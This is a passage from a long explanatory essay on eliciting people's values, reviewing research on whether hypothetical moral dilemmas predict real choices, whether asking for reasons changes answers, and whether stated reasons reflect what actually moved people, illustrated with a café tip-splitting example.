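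| Real | 20 | The same, with real money and video of the shocks |

People kept more money at each step. In the near-real version, where they knew the money and shocks were imaginary, they kept about as much as in the real one (p = 0.91). The sample was small, so the true averages could still differ by roughly £3 in either direction, but that is much less than the original gap of £11. Imaginary stakes therefore can't be the main reason the written answers were so far off. FeldmanHall and colleagues attribute the increase to the richer context, which leaves people less to imagine. The move from one question to 20 graded decisions probably matters too, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

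### One mouse or five

In that experiment, people could gain by hurting someone, whereas in a trolley problem the person deciding gets nothing either way. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, staged a real version with mice. Students at Ghent University first rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice one person for several in ten hypothetical dilemmas. One or two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory with two cages wired to a shock machine. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds five mice in one cage would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to a single mouse in the other. No mouse was actually shocked. Another 83 students only read about the choice and said whether they would press the button.

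In the real version, 16% didn't press the button, while 34% in the hypothetical version said they wouldn't. Students who were more willing to sacrifice one person in the ten dilemmas were more likely to say that they would press it (odds ratio 2.14, p = 0.03), but not detectably more likely to press it in the laboratory (1.35, p = 0.41). However, they had fewer doubts about their decision and felt less uncomfortable.

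Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied to four published commentaries in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* Anthony Evans and Mark Brandt made the most damaging point in those commentaries: finding a significant result in one version and a non-significant result in the other doesn't show that the two differ significantly. They tested the difference directly and found that it was not significant. The published figures give a rough 95% confidence interval for the real choice of 0.7 to 2.7, which includes the 2.14 from the hypothetical version. Bostyn and Roets accepted that their study was too small to settle this, because they had planned it to detect an association in the real version, not to compare the two versions. They had also calculated that the evidence favoured no association by about 5.6 to 1, but they had assumed beforehand that very strong associations were quite likely, which makes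 a modest association look more like none.

Timing could also explain the weaker association. The hypothetical group answered the mouse question straight after the ten dilemmas, when it was easy to stay consistent, while the real group waited at least a week. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that people change many of their answers within a week even when the dilemmas stay the same.

David Plunkett and Joshua Greene combined the students' ratings of sacrificing and not sacrificing into a single score, which came close to predicting the real choices. Bostyn and Roets replied that this score rests on untested assumptions. Plunkett and Greene also argued that trolley problems are designed to show how people think, such as why the same person accepts Switch and rejects Push, and not to sort people into types. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) also defended hypothetical dilemmas, arguing that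 few people ever face a real one but many judge those who do.

Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, objected that the researchers were comparing what people judged appropriate in the ten dilemmas with what people did in the laboratory. Judgements and choices can differ even when both are hypothetical. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, 240 people said either whether an act was acceptable or whether they would do it. Their closeness to the victim affected what they said they would do more than what they said was acceptable.

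Colman and colleagues also pointed out that they had already studied real trolley problems, and objected to deceiving participants. In one of their experiments, reported in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, participants were asked whether a person in a small game show should press a button. Staging the game for real reversed the effect of whether that person was a player or an audience member. As for the deception, students in the mouse experiment were on average 55% sure that no shocks would follow. Only 12 were completely certain, and excluding them did not change the results. But many students may have thought both options were probably harmless, which would make it easier to press.

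### Real shocks to people

Later experiments found more of a connection between people's answers and what they did. In 2025 Bostyn and a larger team published *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, in which 794 participants made a choice involving real people and real shocks. Two volunteers would receive a painful shock unless the participant chose to have a third receive it instead. Participants had answered hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier, and those answers "moderately" predicted their choices. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, an essay for a general audience, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest".

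After watching the volunteers receive the shocks, each participant faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn writes that a person's first decision did not predict the second. A single real act can therefore be a poor predictor of a person's next act, and there is little reason to expect a questionnaire to do much better.

Participants also gave reasons that trolley problems tend to miss. Some thought the person sitting alone deserved to be spared because pain is easier to bear in company. Others wanted to leave the matter to fate. These answers support an objection that *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (December 2025) raises to the mouse experiment. It criticises researchers for treating everyone who presses the button as a "consequentialist", someone who judges acts by their results, without testing why they pressed. If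 people press for several reasons, a scale that measures only one of them will predict their behaviour badly.

In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) gave 15 new trolley problems to 301 people who had answered hypothetical ones four to five years earlier. In the new problems, other participants' $1 bonuses were on the tracks instead of people, and one problem could count for real. People who had always chosen the option with the fewest deaths were 13 percentage points more likely than others to always destroy the fewest bonuses. The link was weaker, and not clearly different from zero, for some other choices, such as pulling the lever when this destroyed at least as many bonuses as doing nothing.

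The answers still predicted some of what people did four years later, which is impressive. Part of what carried over may be how participants approach puzzles, because their own bonuses were safe and they read about trolleys on a screen both times. People who did better on a test of careful reasoning destroyed fewer bonuses. Researchers also repeated the mouse experiment in 2025, and Dickinson describes the results of such attempts with mice as mixed.

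### Votes on Swiss citizenship

The best evidence in favour of hypothetical questions comes from a more ordinary decision, whether to grant someone citizenship. Until a court ruling in 2003, some Swiss towns held secret ballots on individual foreign residents' applications. Voters received leaflets describing each applicant, including their country of origin, education and time in Switzerland. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (2015), Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto showed similar descriptions to a representative sample of the same population and compared the results with the real votes.

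They tested five formats. Some people read a vignette about one applicant, and others read vignettes about two applicants side by side. In the conjoint formats, people saw the same facts in a table, again for one applicant or two. A fifth group saw two tables and had to pick one applicant. The paired table without the forced choice came closest to the real votes. Its estimates of how much each characteristic mattered were within 2 percentage points on average. For example, if coming from one country instead of another raised an applicant's chance of rejection by 20 points in the real votes, an estimate of 18 or 22 would be typical.

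Side-by-side tables may work well because they make people notice the differences between applicants. Their success also owes a lot to how closely the survey resembled the real vote. Voters and survey respondents both read a few facts about a stranger, answered in private and gave up nothing by choosing, although only the votes had real consequences.

As in the experiment about Malaguay, the comparison covers only the effect of each characteristic, so it wouldn't show whether respondents were kinder than voters to every applicant. The ballots were also secret, so researchers couldn't check whether anyone voted the way they answered.

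### What people say they would pay

Economists have studied the gap between what people say and what they do most thoroughly for money. They ask some people what they would pay for something and have others really pay for it, and they call the difference hypothetical bias. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) pooled 83 such comparisons from 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to real payments was 1.35, so in a typical comparison, people said they would pay $135 for every $100 that others really paid. The average ratio was 2.6 because a few studies found very large gaps. This is why older summaries often report that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two or three.

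The gap may be smaller for things people are used to buying. Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt (2020) pooled 77 studies of consumer goods and found that people overstated what they would pay by about 21% on average. Murphy and colleagues found weak evidence that the gap is larger for public goods, such as a protected wetland, which people don't buy in shops. People may also overstate what they would pay for a good cause because supporting it makes them look generous.

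Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the gap:

- **Warnings.** The researcher explains beforehand that people tend to overstate and asks them to answer as if they were paying. This removed the bias in some early experiments, but John List (2001) found in auctions of sports cards that it worked for inexperienced buyers and not for experienced ones.
- **Certainty questions.** People who say yes then rate how sure they are, and the researcher counts the unsure ones as no. If 60 of 100 people say they would pay but only 40 would, and 20 of the 60 are unsure, the totals now match. A researcher who sets the cut-off after seeing the real payments can nearly always arrange this, so it has to work with a cut-off fixed in advance.
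- **Consequences.** The researcher tells people, truthfully, that their answers may affect whether a policy goes ahead and what they pay for it. They then have a reason to answer carefully.

Changing the question format reduces bias less reliably. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named an amount, but Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, which infer what people would pay from their choices, overstated that amount more than direct questions did.

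### Familiar decisions that still go wrong

Surveys have predicted hiring badly, even though hiring is as familiar to employers as voting is to Swiss citizens. In *Walking the Talk?* (2005), Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian sent young men posing as applicants to employers in Milwaukee, then later telephoned the same employers and described a similar applicant with a criminal record. Employers who said they were likely to hire him had been no more likely than the others to call such an applicant back. Employers also strongly favoured white ex-offenders over black ones in practice, but not in the survey. Andrea Forster and Martin Neugebauer (2024) ran a similar test in Germany with about 3,000 applications and also concluded that vignettes are a risky way to predict hiring.

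Unlike the Swiss voters, these employers would have had to live with the consequences of their decision, and they had many other applicants to choose from, whom the survey didn't mention. They also had a reason to hide a racial preference from an interviewer, or may not have known they had one. Familiarity therefore helps only if the question includes what people consider in real life and they are willing to reveal it.

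So in the café example, a researcher could reasonably use stories to estimate how much an emergency matters to people on average, especially if respondents compare two versions side by side. Predicting what one respondent would do as a manager is much harder. Her answer would be most doubtful if she had to pay Jon the extra $15 herself, because she could be generous in the survey without spending anything.

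## Does asking people for their reasons change their answers?

Two of the four versions of the café question ended with "Why?", after the respondent had decided how to split the tips. A researcher could instead ask respondents to think aloud, which means saying whatever passes through their minds while they decide, or to write down their reasons before they choose. (Whether the reasons people give are accurate is a separate question, which comes up later.)

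Asking for reasons after a choice can't change that choice, but it can change later ones. Someone who explains that she split the tips equally because emergencies are nobody's fault may feel bound by that principle in the next story. She also now knows that the researcher wants explanations, so she may start choosing answers that are easy to explain. In a survey of ten stories, only the first answer is sure to be unaffected by the request, and only if the instructions didn't mention reasons and she can't go back and edit. The same applies to the condition in CrowdKing that asked for rationales.

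### Thinking aloud and explaining

Psychologists call a measurement reactive if it changes what it measures. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that some requests for people's thoughts are reactive and others are not. They distinguished three levels of thinking aloud, which Choi and Arguello (2026) summarise in *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*. At level 1, people say aloud what they would otherwise say silently. At level 2, they put something non-verbal, such as an image, into words. At level 3, they justify what they are doing, so they have to produce thoughts they might not have had otherwise.

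Fox, Ericsson and Best's *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011) is a meta-analysis of 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked during a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance (r = −0.03), but people who described or explained their thoughts performed better. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down.

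There are exceptions. In an experiment with 30 younger and 31 older adults, Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*, found that thinking aloud raised the older group's scores on a test of visual patterns. A bigger limitation for value elicitation is that these studies measure accuracy, and a question about tips has no agreed right answer. Thinking aloud could leave accuracy on puzzles unchanged and still make people more generous to Jon.

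People's accounts of how thinking aloud affects them also differ. Choi and Arguello asked 44 people how thinking aloud had affected them during a 30-minute online search about gut bacteria. One said that describing the search led them to second-guess it, and another said it led them to choose a path and stick to it. Nobody did the task silently, so there was no comparison group to check these impressions against.

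### Jams, courses and posters

*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) provides the best-known evidence that giving reasons can make choices worse. In its first study, 49 students tasted strawberry jams and rated them, some after analysing why they liked or disliked each one. The average correlation with experts' ratings was 0.55 for students who only tasted the jams and 0.11 for those who also analysed their reasons.

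In the second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every feature of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's did. Wilson and Schooler thought that analysing reasons drew attention to poor criteria, while evaluating every feature made the options seem more alike.

Experts may be the wrong standard for a matter of taste, though, since a student who likes a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) agreed in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, and instead judged people's choices by how satisfied they were with them later. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia two art posters, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half of the women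 wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them then rated the posters and picked one to take home while no one was watching.

Twenty of the 21 women in the control group took an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 in the reasons group. About three and a half weeks later, an experimenter phoned to ask whether they had hung the poster, whether they planned to keep it, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. On a scale combining these answers, where zero is average, the control group scored 0.26 and the reasons group −0.26.

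Wilson and colleagues suggest that the appeal of a Monet is harder to describe than a joke about a cat. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, and then adopted the opinion those reasons implied. Once they got home and stopped analysing, their usual taste returned. The effect seemed stronger among women who had taken fewer art courses, but the difference was not statistically significant.

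The explanation doesn't fit all the results. Women in the reasons group who took an art poster were also less satisfied (−0.10) than control participants who took one (0.23), even though nearly everyone in the control group made the same choice. These subgroups are small and self-selected, so this may be chance. The control group wrote about something unrelated, so the experiment can't separate the effect of giving reasons from that of spending more time thinking about posters.

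The jam and poster studies are small, and no large preregistered replication of either is widely cited. In a partial replication published in 2000, the psychologists John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at judging advertisements, an intuitive task, but better at estimating facts. This fits the meta-analysis by Fox and colleagues, in which explaining improved performance, because analysis helps with most tasks that have a correct answer.

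Value questions may fall in between. "By hours" is easy to defend in one sentence, since Mara worked twice as long, but it is harder to defend a feeling that docking Jon's share would be mean. If people move towards whatever they can put into words, asking for reasons first would favour the split by hours, and the researcher might mistake that shift for a more considered view.

### Reasons as a remedy for framing effects

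Framing effects look like the result of careless reading, so several researchers have tested whether asking for reasons reduces them. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, reviewed the earlier experiments and ran a larger one:

| Experiment | Framing effect when people gave reasons | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and Fagley (1991) | Gone in two problems | Appeared in a third problem only when people gave reasons |
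| Takemura (1993) | Remained: 54% took the risky option in one frame and 81% in the other | Takemura didn't count this as a framing effect, because most people chose the risky option in both frames |
| Takemura (1994) | Gone | Conflicts with the 1993 result |
| Sieck and Yates (1997) | Smaller in the disease problem | Only after people had thought about it for 50 minutes, and an 18-point gap remained |
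| LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) | No consistent reduction in seven problems | Participants were all Princeton students |

LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 365 students up to seven problems and asked half the students to "briefly tell us the rationale" for each choice. All seven problems produced framing effects. In the disease problem, 28% took the gamble when the wording was about lives saved and 68% when it was about deaths. Asking for a rationale significantly changed the framing effect in only one problem, the choice between surgery and radiation, where it made the effect larger.

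Part of the disagreement is probably statistical. Like the mouse experiment, some of the earlier studies found a significant effect in one condition and a non-significant one in the other, but did not test whether the two effects differed. That test needs many participants. LeBoeuf and Shafir's disease problem had 234 students in four groups, yet the estimated effect of asking for reasons on the framing gap has a margin of error of roughly 23 percentage points, so this problem alone can't rule out a useful reduction. The stronger evidence against one is that asking for reasons did not consistently help across seven problems.

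The procedures also differed. Sieck and Yates made people wait 50 minutes, which may have led them to think of other descriptions or forget the original wording. A brief request for a rationale has neither effect. Someone who has read that 200 people will be saved can repeat the frame as a reason by writing "A guarantees 200 lives".

Comparing groups can also give the opposite impression from comparing individuals. In LeBoeuf and Shafir's second study, 292 students saw both versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart. Among those who said they enjoy hard thinking, 79% chose the same option both times, compared with 65% of the rest. But the wording of the first version they saw affected both groups equally. The students who enjoy hard thinking were better at noticing that they had seen the problem before and repeating their first answer, which the wording had already shaped. Researchers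 who want to reduce the effect of wording therefore have more reason to show people both descriptions before they choose than to ask them to explain a choice based on one.

### Who will read the reasons

People who expect to explain themselves also think about who will be listening. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock argued that this accountability improves thinking only when people learn about it before they form an opinion and don't know what the audience thinks. They must also believe that the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask and is interested in how they reach a judgement as well as the judgement itself.

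If people know their audience's view, it is easiest to agree with it. If they have already committed themselves to a position, they tend to look for arguments to defend it. Even careful thinkers can do worse if they put their extra effort into weighing irrelevant details.

In the café question, a respondent's answer may depend on who she expects to read her explanation. She might favour paying by hours if she expects Mara's union to read it, or an equal split if she expects a carers' charity to. If she knows only that a researcher will read it, she knows less about what view to conform to, though she may guess what researchers tend to think.

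Recent online experiments suggest that accountability can fail to reduce bias even under fairly good conditions. Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, studied the tendency to think better of wrongdoers whose actions benefit us. In one experiment, 967 Americans did a typing task and learned that a "decider" would divide a penalty between them and a more accurate typist. The decider either unfairly gave the other typist the larger penalty or fairly gave it to the participant. Participants rated the unfair decider as slightly more moral than the fair one (4.33 against 4.13 on a seven-point scale). Telling people in advance that they would have to justify their ratings made no detectable difference.

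In the next experiment, with 644 people, the researchers told some participants to expect an audio-recorded interview, and the bias was again no smaller. However, people who weren't told about an interview also leaned towards expecting to explain themselves (4.61 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.50 among those who were told), so the contrast between the groups was weak. In a further experiment, the researchers made everyone accountable, so they couldn't test whether accountability reduces the bias.

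Explaining the bias to people beforehand worked better. In an experiment with 688 participants, it removed the advantage of the unfair decider. People may have corrected themselves, or they may have conformed, since they had been told in the explanation that judgements should depend on fairness and not on personal interest.

*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* gives some reason to doubt that conformity is the explanation. In one experiment with 752 Americans, researchers pressed some participants to answer a moral dilemma one way and others to answer the opposite way. They found no evidence that this changed participants' judgements. Anonymous online workers may care little about pleasing a researcher they will never meet, which would also help to explain why accountability had so little effect on them. People interviewed in person may care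 more.

### Reasons and moral decisions

People seldom reverse a moral decision after considering reasons for and against it. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, had people choose between two options in moral dilemmas and then consider reasons for the option they had chosen, for the other option or for both. People who saw only opposing reasons were a little more likely to switch than people who saw only supporting ones, but most people in every group kept their original decision. Participants also rated reasons for their own choice more favourably. Ahmadi (2019), in *Ineffectiveness of Rational Reasons in Changing Moral Decisions*, reports a similar conclusion from Iran.

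Stanley and colleagues attribute some of this resistance to biased evaluation. But people may also have weighed the main reasons before they decided, because a dilemma about killing one person to save five already contains the best argument on each side. Reasons may have more effect when they are new and people have time to absorb them. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues found that teaching people philosophy did change their views (*Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, 2023).

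Thinking about reasons before deciding has a small effect. The best recent test is *Thinking About Reasons for One’s Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023). Its three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 people, randomly assigned participants either to think of reasons that would justify their answers or to use their intuitions. Those asked for reasons also learned that they would have to explain their answers at the end. Everyone judged whether an action was acceptable in 48 dilemmas. Moral norms forbade the action in half of the dilemmas and required it in the other half. Acting did more good than harm in half of each set.

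This design lets the researchers separate three influences that trolley problems mix together. Their model treats each answer as if the person follows the consequences with probability $C$. If she doesn't, she follows the norm with probability $N$. If she follows neither, she prefers inaction with probability $I$. For a forbidden action whose benefits exceed its costs, as in a trolley problem, the probability of accepting it is

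$$P(\text{accept}) = C + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$$

In the pooled results, $C$ was 0.26 and $I$ was 0.54 whether or not people thought about reasons. $N$ rose from 0.56 to 0.61, a d of 0.31. The raw answers show how little this changed:

| Type of dilemma | Actions accepted out of 12, without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids the action, benefits exceed costs | 4.93 | 4.71 |
| Norm forbids the action, costs exceed benefits | 1.83 | 1.60 |
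| Norm requires the action, benefits exceed costs | 9.93 | 10.15 |
| Norm requires the action, costs exceed benefits | 6.70 | 6.96 |

Added together, the differences amount to about one answer in 48. On the trolley-type dilemmas alone, the effect was not statistically significant.

The shift doesn't seem to come from thinking for longer, because the groups took about the same time. In the third experiment, people who paused to think about their intuitions were no more sensitive to norms than people who went with their first reaction. So something about justification seems to cause the shift. Ng and colleagues suggest that people may reason more about moral rules, or may move towards answers that others approve of, since people tend to think better of those who follow norms.

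The effect may also be smaller than it looks. Baron and Goodwin (2021) argue in *Consequences, norms, and inaction* that some dilemmas used with this model are ambiguous, so an apparent change in sensitivity to norms could be a change in how people read the story. When Ng and colleagues removed five doubtful scenarios, the effect was in the same direction but much smaller.

None of the three experiments included a group that answered the questions without instructions about reasons or intuitions, which is the comparison group that matters for an ordinary survey. A researcher studying the tip jar could randomly assign people to answer without any mention of reasons, to answer knowing they will then be asked "Why?", or to write their reasons first. If the first two groups divide the money alike, the researcher can ask for reasons afterwards without much worry that expecting the question has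 changed the answer.

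## Do stated reasons report what moved the person?

Suppose the café respondent splits the tips equally and explains that emergencies are nobody's fault. That thought may have decided her choice. But she would write the same sentence if she had felt sorry for Jon, or clicked on the first option she saw, and come up with the principle only when the researcher asked for a reason.

### Explanations that anyone could give

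In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe what led them to a choice. When asked why they made it, they look for a plausible cause, using theories about behaviour that they share with everybody else. Their answer may be right, but they are guessing at the cause as a stranger would.

In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The shares choosing each pair, from left to right, were 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. Shoppers said they chose for the knit, sheerness or workmanship. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* describes a similar effect in forcing, a magic trick in which the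 performer makes a spectator pick a particular card and the spectator reports having chosen freely.

The stockings experiment shows that people missed a cause, but not that they got their explanations from a shared theory. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in another experiment. Students read about a woman applying for a job, and the researchers varied details such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The students rated her and said how much each detail had influenced them. Their reports bore little relation to the details' actual effects, except on ratings of her intelligence. But the reports closely matched the guesses of other people, who hadn't read about her, about how such details would affect someone's judgement.

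Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that each student saw only one version of the applicant, so no student could observe the coffee's effect, which was a difference between groups. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may have been right to deny choosing by position. If they looked from left to right and compared each pair with the best so far, position affected which pair they saw last, but they still chose a pair because it seemed better made. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who studied thinking aloud, objected that people can report thoughts they are having much better than they can explain a decision afterwards.

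These are good objections, and they narrow the claim. People can often say what they were thinking about, but they are much worse at saying how much difference each thing made. This is a serious problem for value elicitation, because few people would think to mention the influences described in earlier sections, such as the order of the questions.

### Reasons that are easier to admit

People may also give a reason because it sounds better than the real one. *A Model of Justification* (Ridout, 2020) describes an experiment by Michael Norton and colleagues in which people chose between a man and a woman for a traditionally male job. For some people the man had more education and the woman more experience, and for others it was the reverse. Both groups favoured the man, denied that gender had played a part, and cited whichever qualification he had more of. Any one of these explanations would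 look reasonable on its own, and the pattern appears only when the two groups are compared.

In Ridout's model, a person knows what she wants but allows herself only those options that a decent person could rank first. She then chooses the one she likes best. The more principles a decent person could hold, the more freedom she has to choose what she wants.

This matters for questions of fairness, where people can reasonably defend several principles. In another experiment that Ridout describes, pairs of people earned money on a test, each at a randomly set rate per correct answer, and one member of the pair then divided the total. People with few correct answers and a low rate tended to favour an equal split. People with many correct answers favoured dividing by earnings if their rate was high, and by the number of correct answers alone if it was low. Each group favoured a defensible principle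 that also suited them.

If Mara herself said the tips should be split by hours worked, a researcher couldn't tell from her explanation whether she believed in that rule or chose it because it favored her. A better check would be to ask her about a Saturday when she was the one who left early.

### Moral dumbfounding

Jonathan Haidt pressed people for reasons until they had none left. *Stranger than Fiction* reprints his most famous story, in which Julie and Mark, a brother and sister travelling in France, decide to have sex once. Julie is on the pill and Mark uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it as a secret that makes them feel closer. Most people say this was wrong but struggle to explain why.

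*The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* explains that Haidt's interviewer argued against each reason involving harm. If someone mentioned deformed children, for example, the interviewer replied that the couple had used contraceptives. Eventually people stopped offering reasons, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* reports that the same study included a story about cannibalism and asked students to drink juice that had touched a sterilised cockroach, or to sign away their souls. Haidt concluded that moral judgements usually come from intuition, and that people find reasons for them afterwards.

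According to *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the evidence for dumbfounding consisted for almost two decades of this one unpublished study of 30 people. Edward Royzman and colleagues had meanwhile offered another explanation, that people don't believe the story is harmless. Many participants agreed with possible reasons the researchers gave them, such as harm to the siblings or a rule against incest. Once the researchers excluded these people, dumbfounding effectively disappeared. On this account, someone who says that the siblings will regret it is giving her actual reason. She doesn't accept the interviewer's stipulation that they won't, just as a reader may not accept that one man's body will stop a trolley.

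But agreeing with a reason on a list doesn't show that the reason led to the original judgement. McHugh and colleagues had made this kind of criticism in earlier work. They estimated that Royzman's rule had a false exclusion rate of 50%, compared with less than 10% for a stricter rule of their own. Some people were still dumbfounded under the stricter rule.

Their 2023 research tested people outside the West. Participants judged an act, read three counterarguments, and then chose between saying that there was nothing wrong with it, that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, or that it was wrong and they could give a reason. The second answer counted as dumbfounded:

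| Story | China (42 people) | India (181) | Mainly Middle East and North Africa (253) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex between siblings | 17% | 18% | Not used |
| Eating flesh from a corpse | 31% | 24% | Not used |
| Pushing a man in front of a trolley | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| Stealing a drug to save a wife | 19% | 11% | 12% |

In another Chinese group of 123 people, 38% were dumbfounded by the story about the corpse. About half of the participants in the first Chinese group and in India were dumbfounded by at least one story.

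These figures probably overstate the phenomenon. People who said they had a reason had to type it on the next page, so saying they had none was less work. The researchers also tested whether the rates were above zero, but some careless clicking would be enough to raise them above zero. In every sample, most people either gave a reason or saw nothing wrong.

*Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, by McHugh and colleagues, proposes that the remaining cases arise because people learn from others' reactions that taboo acts are wrong, but never learn why because nobody discusses them. For example, in 2016 a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults. The explanation is plausible, but it suggests that stories about taboos should produce more dumbfounding than stories about much-debated dilemmas. The researchers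 found no such difference in the Chinese and Indian samples.

A person can run out of reasons and still hold a value. Somebody who thinks that cruelty is wrong in itself will have nothing further to say if an interviewer keeps asking why. Dumbfounding is informative when a person keeps her judgement after accepting that her reason doesn't apply, because this shows that something other than that reason supported it.

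### Defending an answer you didn't give

The dumbfounding studies leave open whether people's first reasons were genuine. Experiments on choice blindness avoid this problem by asking people to explain a choice they never made. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first of these, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other face, then asked why they had picked it. In 87% of these cases, people didn't notice the swap at the time. Some explained their choice by citing features that only the wrong face had.

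Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with 12 statements. Some rated general principles, and others rated topical issues such as whether the government should monitor email to fight terrorism. The statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page on a clipboard. When participants turned the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the board and exposed different statements underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that the surveillance "ought to be forbidden" now found her rating next to a statement that it "ought to be permitted".

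The researcher then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed. Participants corrected 47% of the reversals or said, when asked later, that they had noticed them. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed answer, and 53% argued at least once for the opposite of their original view so clearly that three independent raters all agreed they had done so.

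The average accepted reversal moved a person's position by 4.4 points, so these reversals did not mainly involve mild opinions. People noticed a reversal more often when they had given an extreme rating, but they still missed about a third of those reversals. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing.

People may defend a reversed answer for innocent reasons. A person who sees her own mark on a form has good reason to trust the form over her memory, and she may not want to argue about it with a stranger. Surveillance also has serious arguments on both sides, so an informed person could defend either. Still, someone explaining an answer she didn't give can't be reporting what led to the answer she did give. Hall and colleagues' raters inferred people's supposed ratings from their explanations at least as well when the answers were reversed (a correlation of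 0.71) as when they were not (0.59). A coherent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the person holds a settled view.

### When researchers know the cause

Another approach is to influence people's judgements deliberately and see whether their explanations mention the influence. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, advised people for or against pushing in the Push version of the trolley problem. The advice came with or without an argument and was attributed to either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor". The analysis covered the 1,269 people who could later identify both the advisor and the advice.

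| Source | Argument included? | Thought pushing was right when advised to push | Thought pushing was right when advised against |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

The advice changed people's judgements a great deal, but including an argument had no detectable further effect. Each comparison between advice with and without an argument has a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points, so a small effect is possible but a large one is unlikely. ChatGPT wrote the advice in December 2022, and the argument was a few sentences long. A better argument might have had more effect, especially in a less familiar dilemma.

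People did rate the advice as more plausible when it included an argument. Those who followed ChatGPT rated it as a weaker moral authority than the advisor, but found the same words more plausible when they came from ChatGPT. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people followed the advice first and then looked for a way to justify it. That fits the results, but people may also have been impressed because they expected less from a chatbot. The researchers didn't ask anyone to explain their judgement, so this is only indirect evidence about stated reasons.

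Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, did collect explanations. Their 2,159 participants each judged two real disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Some participants then saw how Reddit users had divided over the dispute, how certain each side was, or both, while a control group saw neither. Everyone then judged the dispute again and could explain why they had changed or kept their view. Participants gave explanations for 64% of the judgements.

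A language model sorted 2,744 explanations into eight types, which could overlap. It labelled 60% as moral conviction, the most common type, but an expert who coded 200 of the explanations agreed with fewer than half of its moral conviction labels. Correcting for the model's errors in that sample lowers the figure to about a third. The model was much better at recognising people who said that the crowd had influenced them (13%) or that they had ignored it (8%).

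In the control group, 5.3% of judgements weakened, meaning that people changed their verdict or became less confident. The figure was 15.9% among people who saw how opinion was divided, so about two-thirds of the weakened judgements in that group wouldn't have weakened without that information. Yet people mentioned being influenced by others' opinions in only 38% of their explanations for those weakened judgements.

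Some of this gap may come from who chose to write an explanation. Some of it may also come from honest explanations. A participant who learns that half of Reddit disagrees with her might reread the story, notice that she had been unfair to the sister-in-law, and give that as her reason. The crowd prompted her to think again, but what she noticed may have changed her mind. Chen and colleagues treat the explanations as exploratory and say they can't separate such possibilities.

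### What reasons are still good for

A researcher can learn a lot from a rationale without assuming that it describes what happened in the respondent's mind. Suppose four people read the café story and all choose an equal split. Their reasons lead to different predictions about what they would say if Jon had left to watch a football match:

| Reason for the equal split | Likely answer if Jon had left for a football match |
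|---|---|
| "Emergencies are nobody's fault." | By hours |
| "Mara told him to go." | Equally, as long as she still agreed |
| "People who work together should share." | Equally |
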